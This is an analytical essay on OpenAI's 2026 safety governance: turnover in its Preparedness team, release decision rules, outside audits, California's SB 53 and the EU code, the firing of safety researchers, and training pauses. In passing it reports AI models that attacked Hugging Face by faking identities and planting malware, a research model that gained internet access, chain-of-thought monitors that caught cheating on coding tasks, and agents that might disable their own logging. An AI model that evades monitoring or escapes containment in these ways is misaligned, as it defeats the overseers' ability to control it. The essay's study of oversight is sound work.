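OpenAI's spokesperson also argued for continuity. No head of Preparedness seems to have lasted longer than about nine months, whereas a committee and a written rule can stay in place when people resign. OpenAI still applied the framework to Astra after Sandhini Agarwal had left and Dylan Scandinaro had reportedly stopped leading Preparedness, which is some evidence for this. In late September 2026, OpenAI proposed a requirement that would apply regardless of who was in charge. Developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns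 from rewards.

OpenAI's governance framework still gives the head of Preparedness the right to propose changes, but the company may no longer have anyone in that role.

Finally, testing whether novices can follow a laboratory procedure requires different expertise from testing whether a model can break into a server. One manager is unlikely to be expert in both biology and cybersecurity, and the specialists may learn more from the people training the model than from each other. They do need common thresholds, which OpenAI's framework would set, and someone to compare their results, which would be the job of SAG and Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

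### Whether reasoning research counts as safety work

On this view, Madry's move to reasoning research did not have to be a loss for safety. A person or another model can check a reasoning model's chain of thought (its written steps) for signs that it is planning to cheat or deceive. OpenAI's governance framework treats a model's ability to evade such monitoring as a sign that it is more dangerous. Keeping the chain of thought readable is therefore safety work, and the people who develop reasoning models are well placed to do it.

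In March 2025, Madry and other OpenAI researchers published an experiment in which one model was used to monitor another's chain of thought and detected cheating on coding tasks. This work contributes to safety, but a single paper with several authors doesn't show how much time Madry spent on it. Better reasoning also makes a model more useful to someone building a weapon.

To show that the move as a whole was safety work, OpenAI would need to produce something more specific:

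- goals for Madry's new team that included safety results and not only higher scores
- changes to a released model that came from its safety findings
- a continuing role for Madry in judging whether models were safe to release

The report that he was also helping to run a consulting business by 2025 makes the generous reading harder to accept.

### The three lines of defence

Banks and other companies have long had to decide how far to separate the people who take risks from the people who control those risks, and they usually use a model called the three lines of defence. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) describes how companies such as OpenAI could apply this model.

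- **The first line** develops the product and manages the risks that come with it. At an AI company, this means the researchers and product teams.
- **The second line** gives them expert help, but also monitors and challenges what they do.
- **The third line** is internal audit. Its staff are independent of management, check the work of the other two lines, and report directly to the board.

Preparedness, as OpenAI designed it in 2023, was mostly a second line of defense. It tested models that other people built and could challenge the builders' assumptions. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) also serves as a second line, since it reviews the evidence and recommends safeguards. Moving the subject experts into research strengthens the first line, the teams that build the models, but may leave fewer people whose main job is to challenge those teams.

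Both sides can use the model to support their arguments. Schuett wants the people closest to a risk to manage it, which is also OpenAI's argument. He also reports the criticism that second-line staff often lack the skill to challenge the first line, or don't realise that they see only what it chooses to show them. Working alongside the researchers could help with both problems.

But critics of the model also say that second-line staff can get too close to the people seeking profits and adopt their attitude to risk. At OpenAI, a biologist who has worked with a team for months and wants its AI model to succeed may need more convincing that there is a problem, even if no one has ordered them to ignore a bad result.

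In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal auditors, 75% of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it, but Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. The studies he did find concern internal audit alone. One, a small survey of 37 heads of audit at multinational companies in Germany, found only that managers of audited units perceived a greater fall in risk than managers of other units. The case for separating the lines therefore rests mainly on reasoning about incentives, and OpenAI could reasonably ask for better evidence.

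### The main objections and OpenAI's likely replies

TNW objected mainly that, under the arrangement of August 2026, "no single team now holds the whole picture". Some dangers span more than one subject. The models that attacked Hugging Face coordinated over several months, faked identities and planted malware, so the attack involved both hacking skill and a failure to keep the models under control. A cybersecurity lead and a self-improvement lead could each have seen only half of it.

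OpenAI would probably answer that Jain and SAG see the results from every subject. It could add that Preparedness still existed during the attack, and that nobody stopped the attack for months. That is a fair point, since a separate team evidently does not guarantee that anyone notices. But Jain also oversees everyday misuse and the rest of safety, so she has less time to consider all the results together than a head of Preparedness would.

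Critics also object that merging the teams lets builders assess their own work. According to TNW, they argue that a safety team inside research is less independent and less able to delay or block a product. OpenAI could reply that the subject leads do not make the final judgement, because SAG reviews the evidence. In November 2026, OpenAI also announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) would assess its models, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. The terms cover conflicts of interest, disputes and publication.

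Outside assessors help, but an internal audit team could follow the company's decisions throughout the year. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a mixed option, in which a head of audit inside the company works with outside specialists. OpenAI's governance framework provides for legal and compliance reviews and for external audits of its computer security, but does not mention an internal audit team for catastrophic risk. Such a team would also have limits. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) acknowledges the worry that a company may care about being seen to undergo an audit, regardless of the audit's quality.

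The remaining objection is that people easily neglect a duty they share. Suppose a model could hack into a DNA supplier and remove the block on a dangerous order. The biology lead might take this for a cybersecurity problem, while the cybersecurity lead assumes the biology lead has covered it. Schuett warns about this kind of gap and advises against splitting ultimate responsibility between executives.

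OpenAI would probably reply that each subject has one leader and that these leaders all report to Jain. It could also cite Schuett, who thought that a new AI risk team at a large technology company might itself blur responsibility, because everyone else could assume that the team was handling the problem.

This reply would be stronger if OpenAI had named the leaders. The responsibility chapter of its governance framework lists two OpenAI companies, one American and one Irish, but no individual job. OpenAI had also tried dividing the work in 2025, before it advertised for one person to bring it together again. The company has not explained why dividing the work should go better the second time, though having one leader for each subject may be an improvement.

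### An unwelcome result a week before launch

In a hypothetical case, OpenAI is a week away from releasing a small, cheap model that everyone expects to fall below the High threshold in biology. A tester gives 20 volunteers with basic scientific training a harmless task that stands in for making a pathogen. Nine succeed with the model's help, while three of another 20 succeed with tools available in 2021. If the model made no difference, chance would still produce a gap this large in its favour about one time in 24. The result is worrying, but an executive who wants to launch could reasonably call it inconclusive.

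Under OpenAI's rules, a High rating would require adequate safeguards before release, and SAG would advise the company's leadership on them, regardless of how the company organises its staff.

If the safety team is separate, the tester reports the result on Monday to the head of Preparedness, who does not answer to the person running the launch and has no reason to play it down. On Tuesday, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives all the figures and a request to repeat the test with more volunteers, which will take two weeks. Under the 2023 rules, SAG would also send the report to the company's leadership and board at the same time, so no executive could keep it from the directors.

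The training team hears about the problem late and from outsiders. It spends two days arguing that the two groups of volunteers were not comparable. Preparedness cannot explain why the model has improved, and cannot retrain it. By Friday the company must choose between a delay and a crude filter that would also block ordinary biology students. The warning has reached the right people, but the company is slow to fix the model.

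An embedded biologist might avoid the crisis altogether by testing a version from a month earlier, seeing the jump, and having the training changed. If the result still arrives a week before launch, the biologist knows that the researchers recently added examples about troubleshooting laboratory work. The engineers go back to an earlier version on Wednesday and test it on Friday. If it performs no better than the old tools, they can release it on time.

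But the same week can go badly if the biologist's manager is also responsible for the launch. The manager correctly points out that 20 volunteers are not many, and the two agree to run the test again with stricter marking. This time six volunteers succeed with the model and four without it, and only the second result goes to SAG. Nobody has lied and each decision was defensible on its own, but SAG approves the release without knowing about the first, more worrying result.

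An embedded team is better at fixing the model, but a separate team is better at making sure bad news is reported. A company can have both advantages if subject experts work alongside the researchers and someone not involved in the launch automatically receives every initial test result. OpenAI's argument is therefore a good reason to put testers inside development, but a much weaker reason to give up a separate team, which could be quite small if its main job were to check the embedded testers' work.

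### How to tell integration from dilution

A real merger of safety work into model development would produce the same organisation chart as a slow decline in safety work, but the two would differ in how OpenAI handles particular models.

| Sign | Safety work has joined development | Safety work has faded |
|---|---|---|
| First serious risk test | On unfinished versions, well before launch | On the finished model, around launch |
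| After a bad result | Researchers change how they train the model | They add a filter or explain the result away |
| Published results | Include the first result and any later ones | Include only the last and best result |
| The subject leads | OpenAI names them, and risk is their main job | They stay anonymous, and risk is one duty among several |
| When a lead leaves | OpenAI names a successor within weeks | The post stays empty and nobody mentions it |

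OpenAI does well on the second sign, judging by its July account of the model trained for long tasks. Brockman gave another example in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, saying that OpenAI had assigned a quarter of its production engineers to securing its own systems and had used Astra to look for weaknesses in them. No separate risk team could have reassigned that many engineers. But when the interviewer asked why OpenAI had not tested its containment like this before the Hugging Face attack, Brockman conceded that it could possibly have started a couple of months earlier.

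The evidence on the subject leads is less encouraging because OpenAI has not named them. The company could easily improve how it publishes results, because its governance framework already requires it to record why it accepts a model's remaining risks and under what foreseeable conditions that judgement might no longer hold. If it published those records with the first test results, outsiders could check whether a later problem had met one of the conditions.

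TNW suggested watching whether OpenAI announces its next pause itself or someone else discovers it. OpenAI has passed that test at least once, in August 2026, when it announced that it was slowing development of its next model because of the model's hacking ability. The test cannot detect a case in which an embedded team found something worrying and OpenAI launched the model on schedule anyway.

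## The view that some of this work belongs outside the company

Miles Brundage and several other former employees argue that some of the work on catastrophic risk needs to be done by people outside OpenAI. They say that OpenAI's staff cannot publish everything they find and have trouble judging their own company impartially, and that outsiders have reason to doubt them when they call a model safe. This argument could hold whether OpenAI let products crowd out the work, as critics claim, or moved it closer to the models, as its leaders say.

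### Policy research, testing and auditing

When Brundage left in 2024, he applied this argument mainly to policy research, some of which he thought belonged outside the industry. He thought this was less often true of safety and security work, which he still encouraged people to do at OpenAI. He also wanted some staff to push for good policies from inside the company, and some safety researchers to work independently.

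There is good reason to treat policy research and model testing differently. Someone studying how governments should regulate AI companies can do much of the work with public information, and readers need to believe that the author has no stake in the answer. Someone testing whether a model can help a beginner make a pathogen needs access to the model, preferably an unfinished version without safeguards. An outside tester gains credibility but may lose much of that access.

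Auditors check whether a company ran the tests it says it ran and whether the results support its conclusions. Brundage has since turned to auditing. He proposes that OpenAI keep testing its own models and that auditors check the work, which is a much weaker demand than moving the testing out of the company.

### How publishing limits distort research

A company can mislead the public without publishing anything false. Suppose its economists finish ten studies of AI and jobs, five finding mostly gains and five mostly losses. Reviewers clear all five favourable papers and, after months of revisions, two of the others. Readers see seven sound papers, of which 71% are favourable, compared with half of the original ten. Researchers who notice which papers get stuck may then stop proposing such studies.

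WIRED reported in December 2025 that at least two members of OpenAI's economic research team, once part of AGI Readiness, had left in recent months. Four people familiar with the matter thought the company had become reluctant to publish work on AI's economic harms, according to the report. One of those who left was Cunningham, the economist who thought OpenAI was drifting towards promotional work.

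Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, replied in a memo to staff that OpenAI should not avoid hard subjects. But he argued that a company that puts AI into the world should also build solutions to the problems it identifies. A spokesperson said the team studied disruption as well as benefits. Kwon's position is reasonable for a company, but it helps explain why a researcher might want to leave. Economists often find a problem long before anyone has a solution, so a team that has to wait for solutions will publish less about problems.

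In an earlier complaint, Kokotajlo told Goldman in 2024 of a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Fortune noted that Altman had also criticised Helen Toner, then a member of OpenAI's board, for co-writing a safety paper that implicitly criticised the company. A junior researcher would find such criticism much harder to ignore than Toner, who had a vote on whether Altman kept his job.

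These accounts, which cover governance, policy and economics, are consistent with one another. But they come largely from people who left, and researchers whose papers passed review without trouble had no reason to complain. OpenAI could respond to the accounts by publishing how many papers its reviewers delayed or rejected, and on which subjects.

Freer publishing would not eliminate bias, however. Kokotajlo thought that the majority view around them and their own incentives shape what people at AI companies consider reasonable, leading them to believe that humanity would benefit if their company won the race to AGI. Outsiders have incentives too. Goldman reported complaints that groups tied to effective altruism, a movement strongly concerned with existential risk, fund much of the research on AI's dangers. An institute with such donors might struggle to raise money if it concluded that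 the dangers were small.

### Robinson's resignation

David Robinson reached a similar conclusion after three and a half years at OpenAI in his Atlantic essay of 3 October 2026, "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". He had helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026).

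Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, looks for problems and improves its safeguards. He argued that this method guarantees occasional failures, and that the failures grow with the models' capabilities. His main example was the Hugging Face attack.

He wanted AI companies to work like nuclear power plants or busy airports, which use slow planning and several layers of protection to keep one person's mistake from becoming a disaster. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that he never met a colleague with experience keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, according to Constantin's *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants* (2026).

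Much of this is an argument for bringing outsiders in, which would not make the work independent. A nuclear engineer who joined OpenAI would have the same managers and publishing rules as everyone else there. But Robinson also thought stronger incentives from outside the company were a big part of the answer. He considered staying to fight for changes in staffing and culture, but he and his colleagues had been "so busy sprinting" that they rarely had time even to consider big changes.

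The nuclear comparison works better for a company's procedures than for its models. If three safeguards each independently fail once in 100 attempts, all three will fail together once in a million. Engineers can estimate such figures for pumps and valves because they have decades of records. A model that can find security flaws by itself might defeat all three safeguards with the same trick, so the chance of all three failing could be close to one in 100. Robinson acknowledged part of this difficulty when he called the industry's measures of how well AI systems match human values "coarse". Drills, second approvals and time for planning would still help.

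OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down, and that it was tightening security and working more with outside evaluators. The claim about holding models back had some support. Constantin noted that OpenAI had shelved an Astra launch that same week because the model failed the company's safety tests.

### Brundage's institute for outside audits

Several former OpenAI employees now work at independent organisations. Cullen O'Keefe became director of research at the Institute for Law & AI, and Cunningham joined METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Brundage co-founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) and launched it in January 2026 with a paper that had more than 30 co-authors. Fortune (2026) summed up AVERI's idea as not letting AI companies "grade their own homework".

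In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage described the institute as a think tank that aims to make outside audits effective and universal. He wrote that auditors would verify a company's claims about safety and security, which should reveal any broken promises. They would also compare its systems and practices with common standards, in case the company had kept its promises but promised too little.

Brundage made part of the case for audits in his farewell post. A developer that cannot see how carefully its rivals test their models may assume they are cutting corners and do the same. If all developers trusted the same auditor, each could be careful without fearing that the others were not.

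What an audit can establish depends on the auditors' access. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes AVERI's scale of assurance levels, which runs from limited to very high as auditors get more access and assess more. If OpenAI ran a biology test twice and sent SAG only the better one, an auditor who could read the testers' records would quickly find the missing result, but an auditor who could only test the finished model would be unlikely to notice.

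Brundage also wants auditors to examine whole companies. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed this in a *Scaling Laws* podcast interview, along with weaknesses in Californian and New York law. Company-wide auditing is the part of the proposal most relevant to turnover. Testing a model would not have revealed that Preparedness had no publicly named head for most of 2025, but an auditor of the company would presumably ask who was responsible for each step and when the previous person had left.

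AVERI's main weakness is that companies can refuse to be audited. Brundage learned at OpenAI that companies were working out the norms themselves, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. Without a legal requirement, the institute hopes that business customers and insurers will demand audits. That could work for data breaches and faulty products but is less promising for catastrophic risk. No ordinary insurance policy would cover hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and insurers have little reason to investigate losses they won't cover.

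The institute is also small, having raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies who, Brundage told The Decoder, "know where the bodies are buried". Their gifts suggest that some insiders want outside checks, although it is awkward for an independent institute to take money from people who work for the companies being audited. Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI has said it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing its records for unintended activity by its agents, so AVERI's entire funding would pay for about two weeks of that review.

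In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let METR and three other organisations assess it from inside, which is a step towards what Brundage wants. But OpenAI chose the assessors, and it is unclear what would stop it from ending the arrangement if their findings became inconvenient.

### The case for staying inside

Brundage conceded that he would lose some information about the most advanced models by leaving. In 2024 he did not think this mattered much, because he saw no large gap between the models inside AI companies and those the public could use. That argument is weaker now. The agents involved in the Hugging Face attack were still in testing, so outsiders could have examined them beforehand only if OpenAI had invited them. METR could investigate the incident because OpenAI brought it in.

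Insiders can also act on what they find. In *Ten people on the inside*, Shlegeris (2025) imagines a rushed AI company that largely disregards the risk of misaligned models but employs ten people who worry about it. Their measures have to be cheap, use little computing power and cause colleagues little inconvenience, or the company will reverse them. Within those limits, they can gather evidence of danger, put simple safeguards in place and do alignment research. For example, they could install a monitor that raises an alarm when an agent tries to switch off its own logging, whereas outsiders could only design one.

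Shlegeris, who leads the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, called this "a scary scenario that's worth planning for", so he was not recommending that a company be run that way. Robinson helped write the company's rules, which no outsider could have done, but he left because he saw little prospect of changing how it worked.

In an online debate about resignations like these, one commenter objected to advising safety staff not to quit in protest at poor safety policies, saying the advice didn't apply to people who leave because they can do more elsewhere. A former OpenAI employee added that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant factor in their own departure, but bad safety policies had not. The employee said that the right policies were hard to identify, and that many of those promoted by safety advocates, including the employee, were mostly for show. Better security was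 the clearest exception, but if that had been the reason for leaving, the employee would first have checked what measures OpenAI already had and raised specific objections internally.

That distinction is useful for deciding who should stay. An employee who thinks a biology test is badly designed can propose a better one, but one who thinks the leaders will break their promises has much less to gain by staying, because the leaders may drop any safeguard they agree to when it becomes expensive. Worse, that person's presence may reassure outsiders who should be worried. The distinction is not always clear, though, since the former employee regarded OpenAI's old non-disparagement agreements as a governance issue, while others in the debate counted such things as safety policy.

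### What the law requires

California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI reduce how much the public has to take on trust. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The EU code is voluntary, but signatories such as OpenAI can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
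|---|---|---|
| **Safety framework** | The company publishes it and must follow it; it may redact secrets | The company gives it to the EU's AI Office and publishes a summary where necessary |
| **Models used only inside the company** | The company regularly sends the state a summary of the catastrophic risks | The company assesses risks throughout a model's life, including before release |
| **Outside evaluators** | Optional, but the company must disclose how far it used them | Normally required for the riskiest models, with exceptions |
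| **Named risk officer** | Not required | Not strictly required, but the code suggests one |

SB 53 also requires a company to publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model, and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It defines catastrophic risk as the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. That threshold is far lower than the thousands of casualties in OpenAI's framework.

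The law resembles a plan Kokotajlo described to Goldman, in which companies would make voluntary commitments about dangerous thresholds and lawmakers would use them as a template. The law's weakness is that companies still write their own rules. A company can lower its standards if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days, and the maximum fine of $1 million per violation is small for a company of OpenAI's size.

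SB 53 requires companies to describe their internal governance but does not specify who should be in charge. One way to comply with the EU code includes having an executive, such as a chief risk officer, support and monitor risk management. That executive must not also be responsible for research or products. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, does not fit this description well, but another executive may hold the role, and the code allows other arrangements.

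Leaving the Preparedness post empty is therefore unlikely to break either set of rules by itself. Aviation, one of Robinson's models, has much stricter rules. The US requires scheduled airlines to employ a full-time director of safety and to tell the Federal Aviation Administration within ten days if the post becomes vacant.

### Protection for staff who talk to outsiders

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing or managing critical safety risks. A frontier developer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. These protections do not cover disclosures to journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

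That gap became important in October 2026, when the public learned that OpenAI had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak said the company told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR about the Hugging Face attack. He replied that talking to METR was his job.

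Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026) gives the other two accounts. Balesni had worked with outsiders on keeping AI models easy to monitor, and the researchers' open letter said he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. Wang said OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and told the executive within minutes of opening a sensitive message by mistake.

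OpenAI said an investigation had found a "pattern of misconduct" in handling research information that went beyond sharing it with an outside evaluator. It denied that it had fired the researchers for raising safety concerns but did not say which policies they had broken, so outsiders cannot tell whether it punished them for being careless or for being open. The letter said OpenAI was still developing its policies during the Hugging Face investigation, so staff may have been honestly confused about what they could share.

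Even if Korbak is right about everything, SB 53 may not help him, since METR is not among the recipients it lists. The researchers warned that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak. That would also weaken outside audits, because assessors learn where to look partly by talking to staff. OpenAI agreed with the researchers' request for auditors inside the company and announced the first a month later. It could make those auditors much more useful by publishing a clear rule on what employees may tell them and promising not to punish anyone who follows it.

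## Who could hold back a model

Neither version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the head of Preparedness the right to stop a release, and the second version mentions neither the post nor the team. On paper, then, OpenAI's leaders are right to assume that this power lay elsewhere when they say that a committee and written rules can outlast any manager. Critics who treat the turnover as a loss of safety assume that the head of Preparedness had some of it.

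### The chain of decision

The rules OpenAI published in 2023 and 2025 differ in their details but follow the same basic order. Staff test the model, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, the chief executive or someone they designate decides on behalf of the company's leadership, and the board may overrule them.

| Question | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | The Preparedness team, which also keeps the scorecard | Unspecified staff, who write reports on capabilities and safeguards |
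| Who recommends? | SAG, whose chair settles disagreements | The same |
| Who appoints SAG? | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
| Who decides? | Leadership | Leadership, with an explicit right to accept any remaining risk |
| Who may overrule? | The board | The board, whose Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can review decisions |
| What does the board receive? | SAG's recommendations and a monthly report, without having to ask | A view of the process, and any reports it asks for |

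SAG can advise but cannot block. In both versions of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said that leadership may decide without the group, which has no ability to "filibuster". SAG gained some authority in 2025. It approves the threat models behind the tests, can ask for deeper testing, and makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a particular model. If a product team argued that a cheap new model was only a variant of an old one and needed no tests, SAG could insist on them.

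The same rewrite reduced the Preparedness team's powers. The 2023 rules let the team ask SAG to treat a fast-developing danger as an emergency, but the 2025 version replaced "the Preparedness team" with "we". The 2023 rules also entitled the team to a copy of every recommendation SAG sent to leadership, so its head could check that the worrying findings were still included. The 2025 rules dropped this requirement and no longer gave the head of Preparedness a role. OpenAI made these changes within weeks of the head leaving the post.

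The May 2026 legal framework still mentions the head of Preparedness, but OpenAI referred readers back to the 2025 rules for release decisions.

### A High score and a launch date

Suppose Altman wants to release a new model in two weeks, but testers get past its refusals and find that it gives a beginner real help with making a pathogen. The model therefore counts as High in biology even with its safeguards on.

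Under the 2023 rules, the head of Preparedness has the most influence at the start. The head's team designed the test and enters the score, and a model that still scores High after safeguards cannot be released. The result also goes into the monthly report to SAG, leadership and the board. If the next report is too far off, the team can ask SAG for an urgent review. The rules assign these duties to the team, not its head, so the team can still carry them out while the post is empty. But a fairly junior researcher may then have to defend the score to an executive eager to release the model.

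The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) then assesses the case, and its chair sends leadership a draft of the next steps, such as two more months of work on the safeguards, with a copy to the Preparedness team. The head of Preparedness cannot veto the draft, but can check whether it understates the result and, if so, tell Altman or the directors. If the post is vacant, no one on the team is senior enough to do this comfortably.

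The rule on release has no exception for a chief executive who disagrees with it, so Altman can order the extra work or release the model only to trusted customers, which OpenAI had said could count as a safeguard. He can also approve a change to the score or the framework, since leadership had the final decision on both. Either change would let him launch on time, but he would have to put on record that either the testers or the rule was wrong, and the board was supposed to get the relevant documents automatically.

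The 2025 rules have no second score, so the only question is whether the safeguards are good enough. The head of Preparedness would probably supervise the two reports that go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), since the job OpenAI advertised in December 2025 covered the whole process. If the post is empty, as it was when these rules took effect, the group still receives the reports, but it is less clear who must ensure that both include the testers' worst result.

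The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) can recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones. If it finds them inadequate, Altman can reject the recommendation by judging the safeguards good enough and accepting the remaining risk, without changing a score or amending a rule. The head of Preparedness can object at this point through the company's procedure for raising concerns, as any other employee can. The directors can reverse the decision, but the rules no longer clearly require anyone to send them SAG's advice, so they may have to know to ask for it.

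OpenAI promised to document SAG's reasoning and to publish its own reasons for major releases. Employees may also request a summary of the test results and of SAG's recommendation, with some limits for sensitive material. An employee could therefore discover that Altman had overruled the group, but if the launch was only two weeks away, they would probably find out after it.

### How much discretion the chief executive has

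Coggins and colleagues (2025) went further in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They used affordance theory, which studies what an object or document lets people do, to sort the framework's provisions by how strongly they push the company, from demanding or refusing an action to encouraging or allowing it. They also compared the risks the framework covers with a large catalogue of AI risks compiled at MIT. They found that the framework calls for testing of only a small minority of those risks and allows the chief executive to release very dangerous models.

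The paper's title is right that OpenAI did not commit to any particular safeguard. A model with High capability "must" have adequate safeguards before release, but OpenAI called its list of possible measures illustrative and warned against treating it as a checklist. The pathogen case shows that the finding about the chief executive also follows from the text.

The chief executive's discretion isn't absolute, because the board can reverse his decisions. It also wasn't new in 2025. Leadership already had the final decision in 2023 and could act without SAG, but the rewrite removed a fixed limit that had made this discretion more awkward to use. The rules let Altman release a model against SAG's advice, but there is no public evidence that he has.

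Since the paper came out, California's SB 53 has also begun requiring OpenAI to follow the safety framework it publishes under that law. In the framework, OpenAI states that it does not release a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. A chief executive would break the law by openly releasing a model above that limit, but probably not by releasing one after deciding that the risk was acceptable and having someone write down why.

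OpenAI's 2025 rules also allow it to relax its own requirements if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm the release and judge that relaxing the requirements would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are fairly strict, but leadership would decide whether OpenAI had met them.

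### The Safety and Security Committee

For a short time, the head of Preparedness had a more direct route to the board than either framework provided. When OpenAI created the SSC in May 2024 to advise the board on critical safety decisions, Madry was a member. Altman, other directors and several senior staff were also members, so the committee examining the chief executive's decisions included him and people who worked for him.

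Madry lost the Preparedness job two months later. In September 2024, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, would chair the committee and that Altman was no longer on it. By November 2025 it had four members, all directors, according to *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), an Associated Press interview with Kolter. Removing Altman made the committee more independent, but with no staff members left, the head of Preparedness no longer had a seat either. It is unclear whether Candela ever had one.

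Accounts of the committee's power vary. O'Brien wrote that it could halt a release, while Kolter said that it could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met". Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review a decision and the board may reverse it. These descriptions are consistent if the committee first asks for a delay and the full board intervenes when leadership refuses. Kolter would not say whether the committee had ever stopped or changed a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

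The committee gained some legal backing in October 2025, when OpenAI made agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware to restructure its business. OpenAI promised to put safety decisions before financial considerations. Kolter sits on the nonprofit's board and may attend the for-profit company's board meetings only as an observer. He thought the agreements mostly confirmed powers the committee already had.

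Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the AI policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that he was cautiously optimistic, particularly if the committee could hire its own staff. Without staff, the four directors depend on what the company shows them, because they cannot rerun a biology test themselves. Their power is much more useful if an experienced head of Preparedness is willing to tell them that a test was too easy. They keep that power when the post is empty, but are less likely to learn when to use it.

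Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, joined the nonprofit's board and the SSC in September 2026. He brought expertise in the risk that OpenAI was struggling with that summer. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of permanently losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He put that risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, which means he expected the second and third years to be more dangerous than the first. He stressed that these were subjective estimates.

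Christiano wanted outsiders to judge OpenAI by "externally verifiable behavior and results". By that standard, they can hardly credit the committee with much so far, because any interventions it has made are secret. He did find that the other committee members and OpenAI's leaders were taking the issues seriously.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI held back its own models several times in 2026. Immediately after the Hugging Face attack, it stopped the research jobs in which its frontier models could run code or use tools to reach the internet, then restarted them case by case. On 18 August, it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI cited the attack and early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, and said it would extend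 the Preparedness Framework to cover training more fully.

OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited access to the internet. This time it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026) dates the public announcement to 29 September in China, so OpenAI itself disclosed the pause, but more than a week after it began.

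Nobody has said publicly who ordered either pause. In August OpenAI wrote only that "we" had slowed down. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, discussed the reasons in public. He was probably involved, but he may have been explaining someone else's decision. If the Financial Times is right that Preparedness closed at the end of July, there was no head of Preparedness to order the September pause, and possibly none to order the August one.

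These pauses are good evidence for the leaders' view that OpenAI can stop without a particular person in a particular post. They are weaker evidence that OpenAI stopped because of its written rules. The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cybersecurity capability until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. OpenAI decided on 7 August that Astra might have reached Critical. By 18 August many Astra jobs were on hold, but some training and evaluation continued under stricter security. OpenAI may have regarded that security as the necessary safeguards, or it may have thought that the rule did not apply until it formally rated Astra as Critical on 1 September. Both readings are defensible, but the framework's strictest rule still left OpenAI to judge how much it had to stop.

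OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, but it rated Astra before the new rules were ready.

### New vetoes over training

The August post gave some staff the power to stop work. If OpenAI's monitoring finds a likely breach of an important security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If those teams cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. A fairly junior person on call could therefore stop an expensive training run, which neither framework let the head of Preparedness do.

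In late September, OpenAI proposed documentation for training runs that would ideally become a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is safe enough to continue. The company admitted that it could not yet make safety cases as rigorous as those used in aviation or nuclear power.

Under the process 卜 describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case, estimates the risk separately, and writes a dissenting report to which the training team must reply. The case then goes to senior leaders, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Safety also counts in the performance reviews of the leaders responsible for training. The SSC can see the safety case, and a run stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.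 凤凰网 reported that OpenAI was already putting these practices in place.

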